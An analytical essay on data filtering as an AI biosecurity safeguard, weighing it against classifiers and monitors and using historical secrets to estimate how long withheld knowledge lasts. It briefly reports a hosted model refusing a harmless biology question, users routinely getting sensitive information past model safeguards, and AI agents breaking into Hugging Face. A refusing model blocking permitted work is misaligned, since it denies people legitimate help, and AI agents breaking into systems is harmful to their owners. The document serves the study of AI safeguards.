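In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, publicly explained why the company had decided not to rely on data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data", but it "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". Removing only very specific information had a relatively small effect on what the models could do. Filtering out enough to make a real difference would probably have removed a very broad range of biology and chemistry and made the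 models much less useful to scientists. Wei expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools. The company preferred classifiers, separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of a model. Wei added that the balance might be different for other threats, or for subjects with few beneficial uses.

Wei gave no numbers and did not say whether "this kind of data" meant the documents that tools fetch or examples of tool use in the training data. O'Brien replied that he would want to know how careful the filter was, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, and whether it had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He said that replacing the documents in his own team's work had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Without answers to O'Brien's questions, Wei's account is mainly evidence of what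 one leading developer decided.

Another participant in the discussion made a more general case against filtering. Even if a filter removed every trace of the dangerous knowledge, did no other damage and withstood any attempt to undo it, the system could still reach the knowledge through search, tools and reasoning. To prevent that, the developer would have to either train the model not to use them for harm or monitor what it does. If either works, the developer doesn't need the filter.

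The last step is the weak one, because it assumes that the other safeguard works nearly all the time. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that classifiers can stop many attacks on a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's computers) but are unlikely to stop all of them. In the computer study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. For a system with both safeguards, the chance that a harmful request succeeds is:

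P(success) = P(monitor misses it) × P(system can help, given a miss)

Suppose the monitor misses one harmful request in a hundred. If filtering makes the system unable to help with half of those, the chance that a harmful request gets useful help falls from 1% to 0.5%. But if the system has unrestricted search and the documents are public, it may be able to help with almost all the missed requests, so filtering would achieve very little. The redundancy argument is therefore mostly wrong unless the system has free access to the relevant documents, in which case it is mostly right.

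Filtering might also make monitoring easier. An unfiltered model can answer a dangerous question from memory, so the monitor can check only the question and the answer. A filtered model has to search first, perhaps several times, and the monitor can also check each query and fetched document. The extra steps take time, which could help if someone is reviewing suspicious accounts. Nobody seems to have measured either benefit.

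O'Brien compared filtering to monitoring a model's written reasoning, another simple safeguard that many people dismissed and that may also stop working as models advance. He thought both could still be important layers of protection. This is consistent with his later pessimism, since a layer can be worth having for a few years even if nobody should rely on it alone. He was also thinking mainly of open-weight models, where the redundancy argument fails because the developer has no monitor that could make the filter redundant.

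### Who chooses the tools

With a hosted model, the developer can choose which search tool its app uses, exclude certain sources and record every query. It can then include "no access to these documents" as a condition in a safety case and check that the condition still holds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to learn from its input is an advantage here, because a developer could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted researchers only.

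This control has gaps. Users can paste documents into the conversation, so the developer should repeat its tests with the most useful public documents in the input, even if the app has no search tool. Many customers also use hosted models through an API, which lets them connect their own tools.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives a small, harmless example. A researcher and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked six models to explain why a technique for preparing clinical samples works. Four were open-weight, and the other two were Anthropic's hosted models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. All six had the same search and PDF-reading tools, which the researcher and Quick had chosen. Quick graded the reports and gave the highest score, 85%, to two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 5 got 75%, and Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The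 whole comparison cost $4.59, and DeepSeek's report cost five cents and took under four minutes.

One question with one grader cannot show which model is best, and the comparison did not test the effect of filtering. But it shows how little it takes for a user to give an open-weight model research tools. It also shows that Anthropic's safeguards could still check and block a request after the customer had chosen the tools, although in this case they blocked a harmless one.

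| How people reach the model | Who chooses the tools | What the developer can monitor | Documents the safety case must allow for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | Searches, pasted text and answers | Whatever the permitted tools can reach or a user can paste in |
| A programming interface | The customer | Text that enters or leaves the model | Anything the customer can obtain |
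| Downloaded weights | The user | Nothing | Anything a user can obtain, now or later |

The last row is the hardest to satisfy. A developer can test an open-weight model with the best search software available on release day, but users can connect better software to the same weights a year later. They can also have a second, stronger model find the documents and summarise them for the filtered one, although they may then not need the filtered model. Since the developer cannot enforce any condition about tools, premise 4 is safe to assume for an open-weight model only if no document a user could obtain contains the missing knowledge.

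## How does a growing public literature weaken the argument?

The safety argument can weaken after release even if the filter worked perfectly, because people keep publishing. Suppose the chess developer removed everything about the King's Gambit, and no public document filled the gap on release day. Material published later can still weaken the argument in four ways.

Somebody may publish the missing fact itself. For example, a chess magazine might tally the results of 200,000 games and print how often club players win with the King's Gambit. Premise 4 would then be false for every system with a search tool.

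People also repeat known facts in words that a filter misses. A blogger explains the opening without naming it, or a student posts study notes that a chatbot made from a chapter about it. Chess players learn nothing new from these, but each one gives the filter for the next training run another chance to fail. If a classifier as good as O'Brien and colleagues' had an independent 2% chance of missing each rewording, the probability that at least one of 50 got through would be:

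1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

In practice, a filter's misses aren't independent, because rewordings that share an unusual feature may all get through together. A model may also learn very little from one leaked page. Still, the number of leaks rises with the number of copies, even if the filter works as well as before.

Findings on related topics can shorten the derivation of missing knowledge. In the Vienna Game, a different opening from the King's Gambit, White can offer the same pawn one move later. An article on the Vienna might explain how to attack along the file that the pawn has left, without mentioning the King's Gambit. A filter would have no basis for removing the article, but a model trained on it would have less left to work out. Under strict deduction, adding true facts never reduces what a reasoner can derive, so the effects of such articles accumulate.

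A new public dataset can replace a withheld one. Two years after the developer deleted 50,000 games that began with the King's Gambit, an online chess club releases every game its members have played. Anyone can now pick out the relevant games and fine-tune an open-weight model on them. This helps attackers, who often have the computing power but lack the data. When Maiwald and colleagues used the excluded sequences to repair their protein models, performance on other proteins hardly suffered. At 650 million parameters, the error on non-viral proteins rose by less than a tenth as much as the error on viral proteins fell. For a model like this, the protection lasts about as long as the data stays hard to get.

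### Fixed weights and a growing library

A released model's weights stay the same unless someone changes them, so a closed-book exam in 2029 should give the same result as one in 2026. An open-book exam may not. If D(t) is the set of documents that the system can fetch at time t, then what it can derive is:

Ω(K ∪ D(t), R, d)

K, the model's own knowledge, stays fixed. D(t), the public literature at time t, mostly grows, since journals retract few papers and copies of those usually survive. R, the set of rules the system can apply, can also grow a little, because a new paper may explain a method that the model can follow when given the text. A developer who passes an open-book exam on release day has therefore tested the system only with the literature available that day.

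A newly trained model learns from recent text, so it doesn't inherit its predecessor's gaps. The term list that O'Brien and colleagues used came from a fixed set of documents and can't contain a name coined next year. Maiwald and colleagues trained on a 2021 release of a protein database and identified the viral proteins by their labels in a public catalogue of species. A developer who uses a current release has to sort five more years of entries and trust their labels too. The developer should also run the updated filter over the old text, because the earlier filter may have missed a term that has since become important.

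Kyle O'Brien has pointed out that accounts of AI incidents also become training data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and people discussed the attack publicly in detail. O'Brien wrote that future models will train on that discussion, including the post-mortems, unless developers filter it out. He thought it unclear how much this would help a misaligned model. Suppressing the post-mortems would be a bad trade, because security staff need them to prevent a repeat. Filtering is better, because people can still read a document that a developer leaves out of the training data, though a system with a search tool may read it too.

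### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a medical hypothesis that was implicit in the published literature but nobody had stated. It concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten too much in the cold.

Swanson's method, as *EpiphaNet* describes it, was to link two subjects, A and C, through a third, B:

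1. He searched for articles on Raynaud's (C) and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells unusually stiff (B).
2. He then searched for articles on those blood properties that did not mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of these reported that fish oil in the diet (A) made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

Swanson drew on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about the blood changes that might relieve Raynaud's to suggest that fish oil might help people with the disease. No citations connected the two groups of articles. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a review of Swanson's work, explains his term for this, "undiscovered public knowledge", as published knowledge buried in fields whose researchers are unaware of one another. Swanson later found similar links between magnesium and migraine, and also studied the literature on viruses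 as weapons.

The inference was plausible but not certain, since fish oil might improve the blood without relieving the symptoms. Researchers at Albany Medical College tested it in a controlled trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take capsules of fish oil or olive oil, then timed how long cold took to set off an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which isn't caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit.

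Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for his idea. The support is modest, because the trial was small and the differences were only just statistically significant. The trial also showed which patients the treatment helps, which the 59 articles had not established.

If the conclusion had been hazardous, a developer could have prevented the inference only by removing one of the two harmless literatures, and would have had to know about the link in advance. But Swanson first had to find the two literatures, a step the models in *Reconstruction* could skip.

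Later attempts to automate the search show how hard that step is. In 2004, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything that might have an unstated link to Raynaud's by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th, and a more elaborate score put it 1,512th. Ten years later, *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and trained a classifier to discard unhelpful linking concepts. This cut the linking concepts from 1,852 to as few as 47, and fish oil rose from 141st place to 45th with the best settings. Someone who could easily test 45 treatments would have found the right one, but a hospital that needs a 17-week trial for each could not have worked through the list.

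### Predicting the next discovery

Modern systems for literature-based discovery rely less than earlier ones on which words occur together. According to *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026), they build knowledge graphs, networks in which each link is a stated relationship such as "drug X treats disease Y", and then predict which links are missing.

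*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Sony AI. Its graph contains about 7.1 million relationships between 255,000 biomedical things, such as genes, drugs and diseases. For each pair, the system looks at how the surrounding links have changed over the years, and a small language model reads sentences that mention one of the two but never both. The system then estimates how likely each of 23 kinds of relationship is. Trained on relationships published up to 2020, it recovered about two thirds of the test relationships that first appeared later, compared with 6% for random guessing.

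Besold and colleagues also cut off the data at 1990, 2000 and 2010 and checked the predictions against findings from the following ten years. Averaged across relationship types, the share of new findings that the system had predicted fell by only 8% over the decade, with almost the same pattern for all three cutoffs. They conclude that many discoveries are predictable from the literature years in advance.

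That may be too strong. The language model in the system dates from 2024, and its developers trained it on text of unknown age. Besold and colleagues consider leakage very unlikely but can't rule it out. It seems a serious worry for a 1990 cutoff, because the model has probably read about much of what happened afterward. Besold and colleagues also could not measure how many predictions in these historical tests were false, since an unconfirmed prediction may be wrong or just early.

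The number of predictions is also a problem. On ageing alone, the system produced 1,543,297 hypotheses above its confidence threshold. After further automatic selection, biologists chose three to test in the laboratory, and experiments supported two. Both were previously undocumented interactions involving genes with a role in cancer. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the other 1.5 million hypotheses because experts chose the three for their interest and relevance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues more generally that most paths through a large knowledge network are scientifically meaningless, and that only experiments can show which are correct.

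The literature left after filtering may imply many hazardous conclusions, but a model would have to pick them out from among far more wrong ones.

### More papers, and more of them by machine

The number of possible connections between papers grows faster than the literature. A literature of n papers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if it grows by 9% a year, the number of pairs grows by about 19%.

Monthly submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, grew at a rate of roughly 9% for three decades, according to Contaldi (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, submissions were 30% higher than a year earlier, and they reached a record 40,363 in September. In October, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers.

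Contaldi found that growth sped up between December 2025 and February 2026, just after companies released AI models that can work on their own for long periods. One such model collected and analysed the data for his paper and wrote the first draft. The timing alone doesn't prove that the models caused the faster growth. But single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70% within a year, as one would expect if researchers were using AI for work they once shared with colleagues.

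The increase was very uneven. Mathematics papers outside computer science more than doubled between September 2025 and September 2026, from 3,945 to 8,203. In high-energy physics, annual growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22%, while growth in experimental papers slowed from 14% to 11%. Submissions in quantitative biology fell by 3%, although most biologists post preprints elsewhere.

The literature seems to be growing fastest where researchers can produce results by reasoning and writing. This weakens safety arguments that rely on gaps a model could close by deduction, because each new theorem may supply one of the steps. There is less evidence of faster growth in the laboratory measurements that would fill the other kind of gap. The number of papers is also a poor measure of findings, and if many of the new ones are thin or repetitive, the stock of useful facts has grown by much less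 than 30%.

AI has also changed how papers read. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked 379 words that language models overuse, such as "delves", in about 1.2 million open-access papers. They estimate that 89% of new biomedical papers contained some AI-assisted writing by December 2025, up from about half during 2024. Such writing was least common in methods sections, but it still appeared there in more than half of papers.

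This is evidence of AI editing papers, not of AI doing the research. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) cites a separate count of about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024, but a paper can be AI-related even if no AI wrote any of it. The change in wording probably affects filters most when they use a classifier trained on older papers, since it may have learned habits of style that authors no longer have. A list of technical terms should hold up better, because the overused words are general ones and terms such as gene names stay the same whoever is writing.

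Large amounts of AI-written text could also make the literature less useful to someone trying to fill a gap. *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* mentions an attack in which a single false abstract, written by a language model, distorted a medical knowledge graph. A developer shouldn't rely on such errors as a safeguard, because they also mislead doctors and honest researchers, and better models may learn to spot them.

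### Controlling data at the source

A developer can't stop other people from publishing. Governments, funders and the researchers themselves have more influence. The most detailed proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts biological data into five levels by how much it might help an AI model gain dangerous abilities.

| Level | Kind of data, in general terms | Proposed access |
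|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | People with verified identities |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans | Approved uses, with a secure environment |
| 4 | Virus variants more dangerous than the known natural ones | Screening beforehand, with a secure environment |

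In a secure environment of this kind, researchers run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading it, and they can take out only results that pass a check. Health researchers in England already work with patient records this way, through OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, the operators would also stop researchers from taking out the weights of any model trained on it.

Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to newly created data, which makes the plan more realistic but limits what it can do for existing models. The viral sequences that restored the filtered protein models are already public and would stay public. The controls could still keep better data from becoming public, especially measurements of what particular changes to a virus do. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if such data stayed under control, releasing open-weight models would be less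 worrying, since an attacker would have less to fine-tune them on.

The plan depends on the stated assumption that a model needs data closely related to the ability in question. Some models already predict, from sequences alone, how well viruses function. If models can generalise that far from ordinary data, the levels would need revision. The plan would also have to cover both private companies and publicly funded scientists. Because data crosses borders easily, it would work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopted similar rules.

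### Withholding the method

Researchers can also redact a finding, publishing it without its hazardous details, or stage its publication, telling the people who can fix the problem first and everyone else later. Either can delay a direct leak, but announcing that a finding exists also gives away information. If a grandmaster declares that the usual defence to the King's Gambit loses by force and refuses to print the moves, other players learn that the search is worth their time and roughly where to look.

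A large example came in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

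The companies said the threat was not immediate. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and uses different mathematics that does not share these weaknesses. Both companies brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. So the secret mainly has to be kept until enough people have switched, although messages already intercepted could remain at risk.

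The day before, Goldwasser (2026), an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, an argument against relying on secrecy. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories, and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but the two companies cited the article with approval in their statement.

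The facts of the case support Goldwasser's point. The companies themselves say the weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so anyone with a strong enough model could find them without access to the companies' files. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, though they did not say whether these were the same ones. A year of secrecy may still be worthwhile if the world uses it to switch, but secrecy would be a poor basis for claiming that a model will remain unable to find the attack.

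Secrecy also makes it harder to know which methods to trust, because cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was just choosing its new standards and public attacks would show which ones deserve confidence. Researchers who can't see the December findings can't check them or look for related flaws. On 30 November, however, Anthropic did publish a separate attack on some of the newer methods. According to Goldwasser, that attack would require astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten systems in use today.

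The case for controls looks stronger in biology. Producing the data takes laboratories, money and expertise, so fewer people can recreate a withheld measurement than can rediscover a mathematical weakness, and a software update cannot protect people from a new virus. But controls would also hinder science. Bloomfield and colleagues note that US committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary and obscure decisions. They therefore propose fixed deadlines, a right of appeal and public money for the secure environments, which small laboratories could not afford to build.

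They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing saves lives. That exception seems right, but nobody can withdraw the data when the outbreak ends. After each major outbreak, more of the data the controls were meant to protect would be permanently public.

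## How long did withheld technical knowledge stay withheld in the past?

Governments and companies have often kept technical knowledge secret, and in some cases we now know when outsiders worked it out. These cases are a rough guide to premises 3 and 4, though they involve people rather than a filtered model.

| What others withheld | Who recovered it | From what | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
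| How to design a nuclear weapon | Three physicists with new doctorates | Unclassified literature | About three years, starting 19 years after the first weapons |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman | Open research and their own reasoning | Just over six years |
| A practical public-key cipher | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman | Diffie and Hellman's idea and number theory | Under three and a half years |
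| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers | Eli Biham, Adi Shamir, Sean Murphy and others | Published ciphers | At least 14 to 16 years |
| Flaws in software | Various people | The software itself | 6.9 years on average |
| The origin of the numbers behind standard elliptic curves | Anthropic researchers with a Claude model | The published numbers | About 29 years, but under 30 minutes for the model |

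The table has a strong selection bias, because secrets that nobody has recovered are missing from it. Suppose governments had a hundred technical secrets in 1970, and outsiders have since recovered ten of them, each after about six years. A table of those ten would make six years look typical, although the other ninety have lasted more than fifty. There is also a smaller bias in the other direction, because people who recover a secret may keep quiet about it. Some secrets therefore probably lasted less time than the public record suggests. Because of these biases, the average of the last column shouldn't be used as a forecast.

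### A weapon design from open sources

In spring 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, a US centre for nuclear weapons design, began the Nth Country Experiment. France had become the fourth country with nuclear weapons in 1960, and analysts wondered how many more would follow. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what a few capable physicists with no nuclear weapons experience could do using only unclassified information.

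According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Livermore chose two physicists with recent doctorates. A third joined in March 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The physicists could use open literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal an answer through a facial expression. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. It ended with a hypothetical test in April 1967, and the design was judged credible.

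Favourable conditions help explain why the work took only three years. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known, and they could read two decades of openly published research in neighbouring fields. A similar team in 1946 would probably have needed much longer to work out the same secret. The three may also not have been fully isolated from classified information, since their report has an appendix on possible security leaks they noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature.

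The US Department of Energy removed the bibliography when it released the report, although the physicists had used only unclassified sources. A list of the right documents would save the next team much of the searching, as the reference lists in *Reconstruction* did for the models.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

The experiment ended with a design on paper. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that making nuclear weapons takes much more than documents. They draw on the history of how the weapons spread and on designers' recollections. The National Security Archive calls their paper the classic account.

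MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons takes practical engineering skill and judgement, which people acquire by working on real designs and having senior colleagues criticise their proposals. Documents capture little of this knowledge, so it passes mainly from person to person. If a country stops designing weapons and its experienced designers retire without training successors, it loses that knowledge. Anyone who wanted the weapons later would still have the documents, but would have to reinvent much of the rest. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that the weapons would then, in a qualified sense, have been "uninvented". They think that even a ban on nuclear tests could cause some of this loss.

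Frank held a similar view. After the war, many people believed the bomb depended on a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. Frank accepted that stolen blueprints would reveal some basic facts, but thought most technical people would find it much harder to pass on understanding.

The Livermore result is mostly compatible with this. Nobody built the device, and the National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material the biggest barrier to getting the weapons. But the experiment counts against the claim that design itself requires an apprenticeship, because the three physicists had no experienced weapons designers to teach them. They did, however, rely on skills from their doctorates as well as on documents.

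If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a gap in skill can widen as skilled people retire, while a gap in facts mostly narrows. A safety argument based on missing knowledge might therefore become stronger with time if that knowledge never appears in text, but data filtering would not be the reason.

Counting on such a gap to last would still be risky. The first weapons designers had no teachers, so a group with enough money and talent could reinvent the skills it lacks. Video can also show technique that text conveys badly, which may be why the novices in the 2026 laboratory trial found YouTube more useful than any AI model. A machine that carries out a delicate step can remove the need to learn it.

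The argument also applies much better to some fields than to others. The Livermore team assumed that a small weapons programme would need a reactor, factories and several hundred staff. Someone trying to rediscover a cryptographic secret may need only a computer and some mathematics.

### Two secrets in cryptography

People who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes this step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a different one for decrypting.

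James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ proved in January 1970 that two people could, in principle, communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that this had seemed obviously impossible, so nobody had a reason to look for a way to do it. He then came across a 1944 telephone company report describing a system in which the recipient of a call hid the speaker's words by adding noise to the line, then subtracted the noise. This showed that a recipient could help disguise a message without sharing a secret with the sender. Ellis thought of the general proof in a few minutes, in bed one night.

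A practical method took nearly four more years. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and it is almost the same as the RSA cipher that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman later published. In RSA, the recipient picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product N, here 33, and another number e, say 3. The sender turns a message M into the coded message C:

C = Mᵉ mod N

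"Mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If the message is 4, then 4³ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. The recipient uses the two primes to calculate a decrypting exponent, here 7, and 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper would have to work out the primes from N, and nobody at the time knew a practical way to do that when N is very large. In Cocks's version, the encrypting exponent e always equals N.

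Diffie and Hellman presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, and RSA followed in April 1977. They did not know about the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ disclosed that work only in 1997, so it kept its papers secret for more than 25 years after Ellis's proof, but it alone had the idea for less than a quarter of that time.

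The outsiders were also faster. They took ten months to get from the published idea to a practical cipher, while GCHQ took three years and ten months. One likely reason is that far more people can work on a published problem. Ellis had left the practical side to others because his number theory was weak, and only a limited number of people inside a secret agency could work on it.

The outsiders also found things that GCHQ had missed. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) notes that the British had not thought of digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. Businesses needed them more than armies did. Ellis adds that nobody in the secret community anticipated another family of public-key ciphers, although these turned out to be weak. So people who hold a secret can't assume that outsiders always know less than they do.

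Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for much longer. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that the IBM team behind DES knew the method by 1974, three years before the cipher became a US standard. After discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, because they would have revealed a powerful attack on many other ciphers.

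The attack uses pairs of messages, a and b, that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. A cipher like DES mixes a secret key k into each message by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The key then cancels out of the difference between the two:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The cipher next passes both results through lookup tables, which produce some differences more often than others. The attacker can work out parts of the key by following the most likely differences through many rounds for a huge number of pairs.

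Some of these ideas appeared in a 1988 attack on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without revealing the technique, and Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir soon published several papers, but their best attack on the full DES needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considers infeasible. The IBM team had designed the lookup tables to resist this method, so its eventual publication did little harm to DES.

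IBM had protected its cipher before anyone outside published the attack, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding findings about cryptography that is already in use. The secrecy also made people suspect that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness in DES, and it left designers elsewhere, including FEAL's, not knowing which attack they had to prevent.

It isn't clear why differential cryptanalysis stayed secret more than twice as long as the idea of public keys. Both follow from mathematics that anyone could study, and outsiders had the complete DES cipher, from which they reverse-engineered several of its design rules. Coppersmith, who helped design DES, does not explain the delay. An expert who knew both secrets in 1974 probably could not have predicted which would last longer. A developer estimating how long a deducible fact will stay hidden has the same difficulty.

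### How long software flaws stay secret

Data on software flaws partly avoids the table's selection bias, because researchers can start with a collection of secrets and see how many get out. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 such flaws and the programs that exploit them. Many of the flaws were still secret at the time.

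The software flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. According to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, a quarter became public within 1.5 years and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted how long it would stay secret.

A simple model roughly fits these figures. If every flaw has the same constant chance of becoming public, whatever its age, then:

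share still secret after t years = e^(−t ÷ 6.9)

Here e is about 2.718. By this formula, a quarter of the flaws should be public after 2.0 years and a quarter should still be secret after 9.6 years, which is close to what Ablon and Bogart found. In this model, a flaw that has stayed secret for five years is as likely to become public in its sixth year as a new flaw is in its first. The time a particular secret has already lasted would then be weak evidence that it will continue to last.

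The constant chance is 13% to 14% a year. But Herr, Ablon and colleagues' *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* gives a RAND estimate of only 5.7% a year for how often someone else independently finds a flaw. This estimate also depends heavily on the length of the period counted, so neither figure is a general rate at which secrets get out.

The number of secrets matters as well. Suppose a safety argument depends on ten withheld facts, each with an independent 5.7% chance of rediscovery per year. If any one of them would be enough to cause the harm, the chance that the argument fails within a year is:

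1 − 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 44%

If the harm requires all ten missing facts, the chance is almost zero, so a developer has to know how the facts combine before using such a rate.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample was small and possibly unusual. It also notes that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about rival agencies finding them in secret. A rival that finds a flaw has good reason to hide it, so the true rate of rediscovery could be higher. The figures also come from a time when people did most of the searching without capable AI.

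### The forgotten seeds

In October 2026, an AI model solved a cryptography puzzle that people had failed to solve for years. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the web. Each curve came from a seed, a string of 160 bits that looked random. The NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen seeds that produced weak curves.

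The best clue was a story about Jerry Solinas, a long-serving NSA employee. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), he was said to have made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, something like a request for a pay rise. But neither he nor the colleague who wrote the code could remember the details. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) describes the method as lost, so by then there may have been nobody left who could reveal it. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the answer in October 2023, but nobody claimed it for three years.

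An Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude, without mentioning the joke sentence. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The story about the sentence was wrong. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote a program of his own to confirm the real method:

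1. Take the time on the computer's clock, in seconds, and use it to start an ordinary random number generator.
2. Cut the generator's output into pieces of 160 bits.
3. Try each piece as a seed until one gives a suitable curve.

Nobody could search all 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, but the NSA made the seeds in 1997 and 1998, which contain only about 63 million seconds. A computer can try each second as a starting point and see whether a published seed comes out, even if it has to check several thousand pieces each time, so the computing was easy for anyone who thought of this method. The false story probably held people back by leading them to look for the wrong kind of answer, and the model may have benefited from not being given it.

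The result also makes it much less plausible that the NSA deliberately chose a weak curve. Valsorda calculates that this method would have given the agency only about 2³⁰ seeds to choose from, far too few to find a rare weak curve.

The difference between 29 years and 30 minutes is worrying for a safety argument. Nearly all the other times in the table come from human searchers, so a developer who uses them to predict how long a model will take is assuming that it searches no faster than people do. But this is only one case, and a favourable one, because Anthropic chose the problem and the model could confirm its answer at once by reproducing the published seeds exactly.

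The recovery is also incomplete. The method produces about twice as many suitable seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda and others have found no good explanation for why the agency left out the rest. The published seeds may not contain enough information to determine the reason.

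## How long have such arguments lasted for AI systems?

AI developers have justified releases with inability arguments only since about 2023, so their record is much shorter than that of governments and cipher designers. In most cases, a company tested its newest model, found it generally too weak to help with something dangerous, and released it. In other cases, the argument relied at least partly on the developer having kept certain knowledge out of the training data.

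| Date of claim | Model | Basis of the claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General inability | Anthropic could not make the same claim for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | General inability in biology | OpenAI stopped making the claim for its newest model in July 2025 |
| June 2024 | ESM3-open, a protein model | No viral data | The gap remains, but researchers closed similar ones for under $80 |
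| February 2025 | Evo 2, a genome model | No genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Under an hour of fine-tuning restored part of the missing ability |
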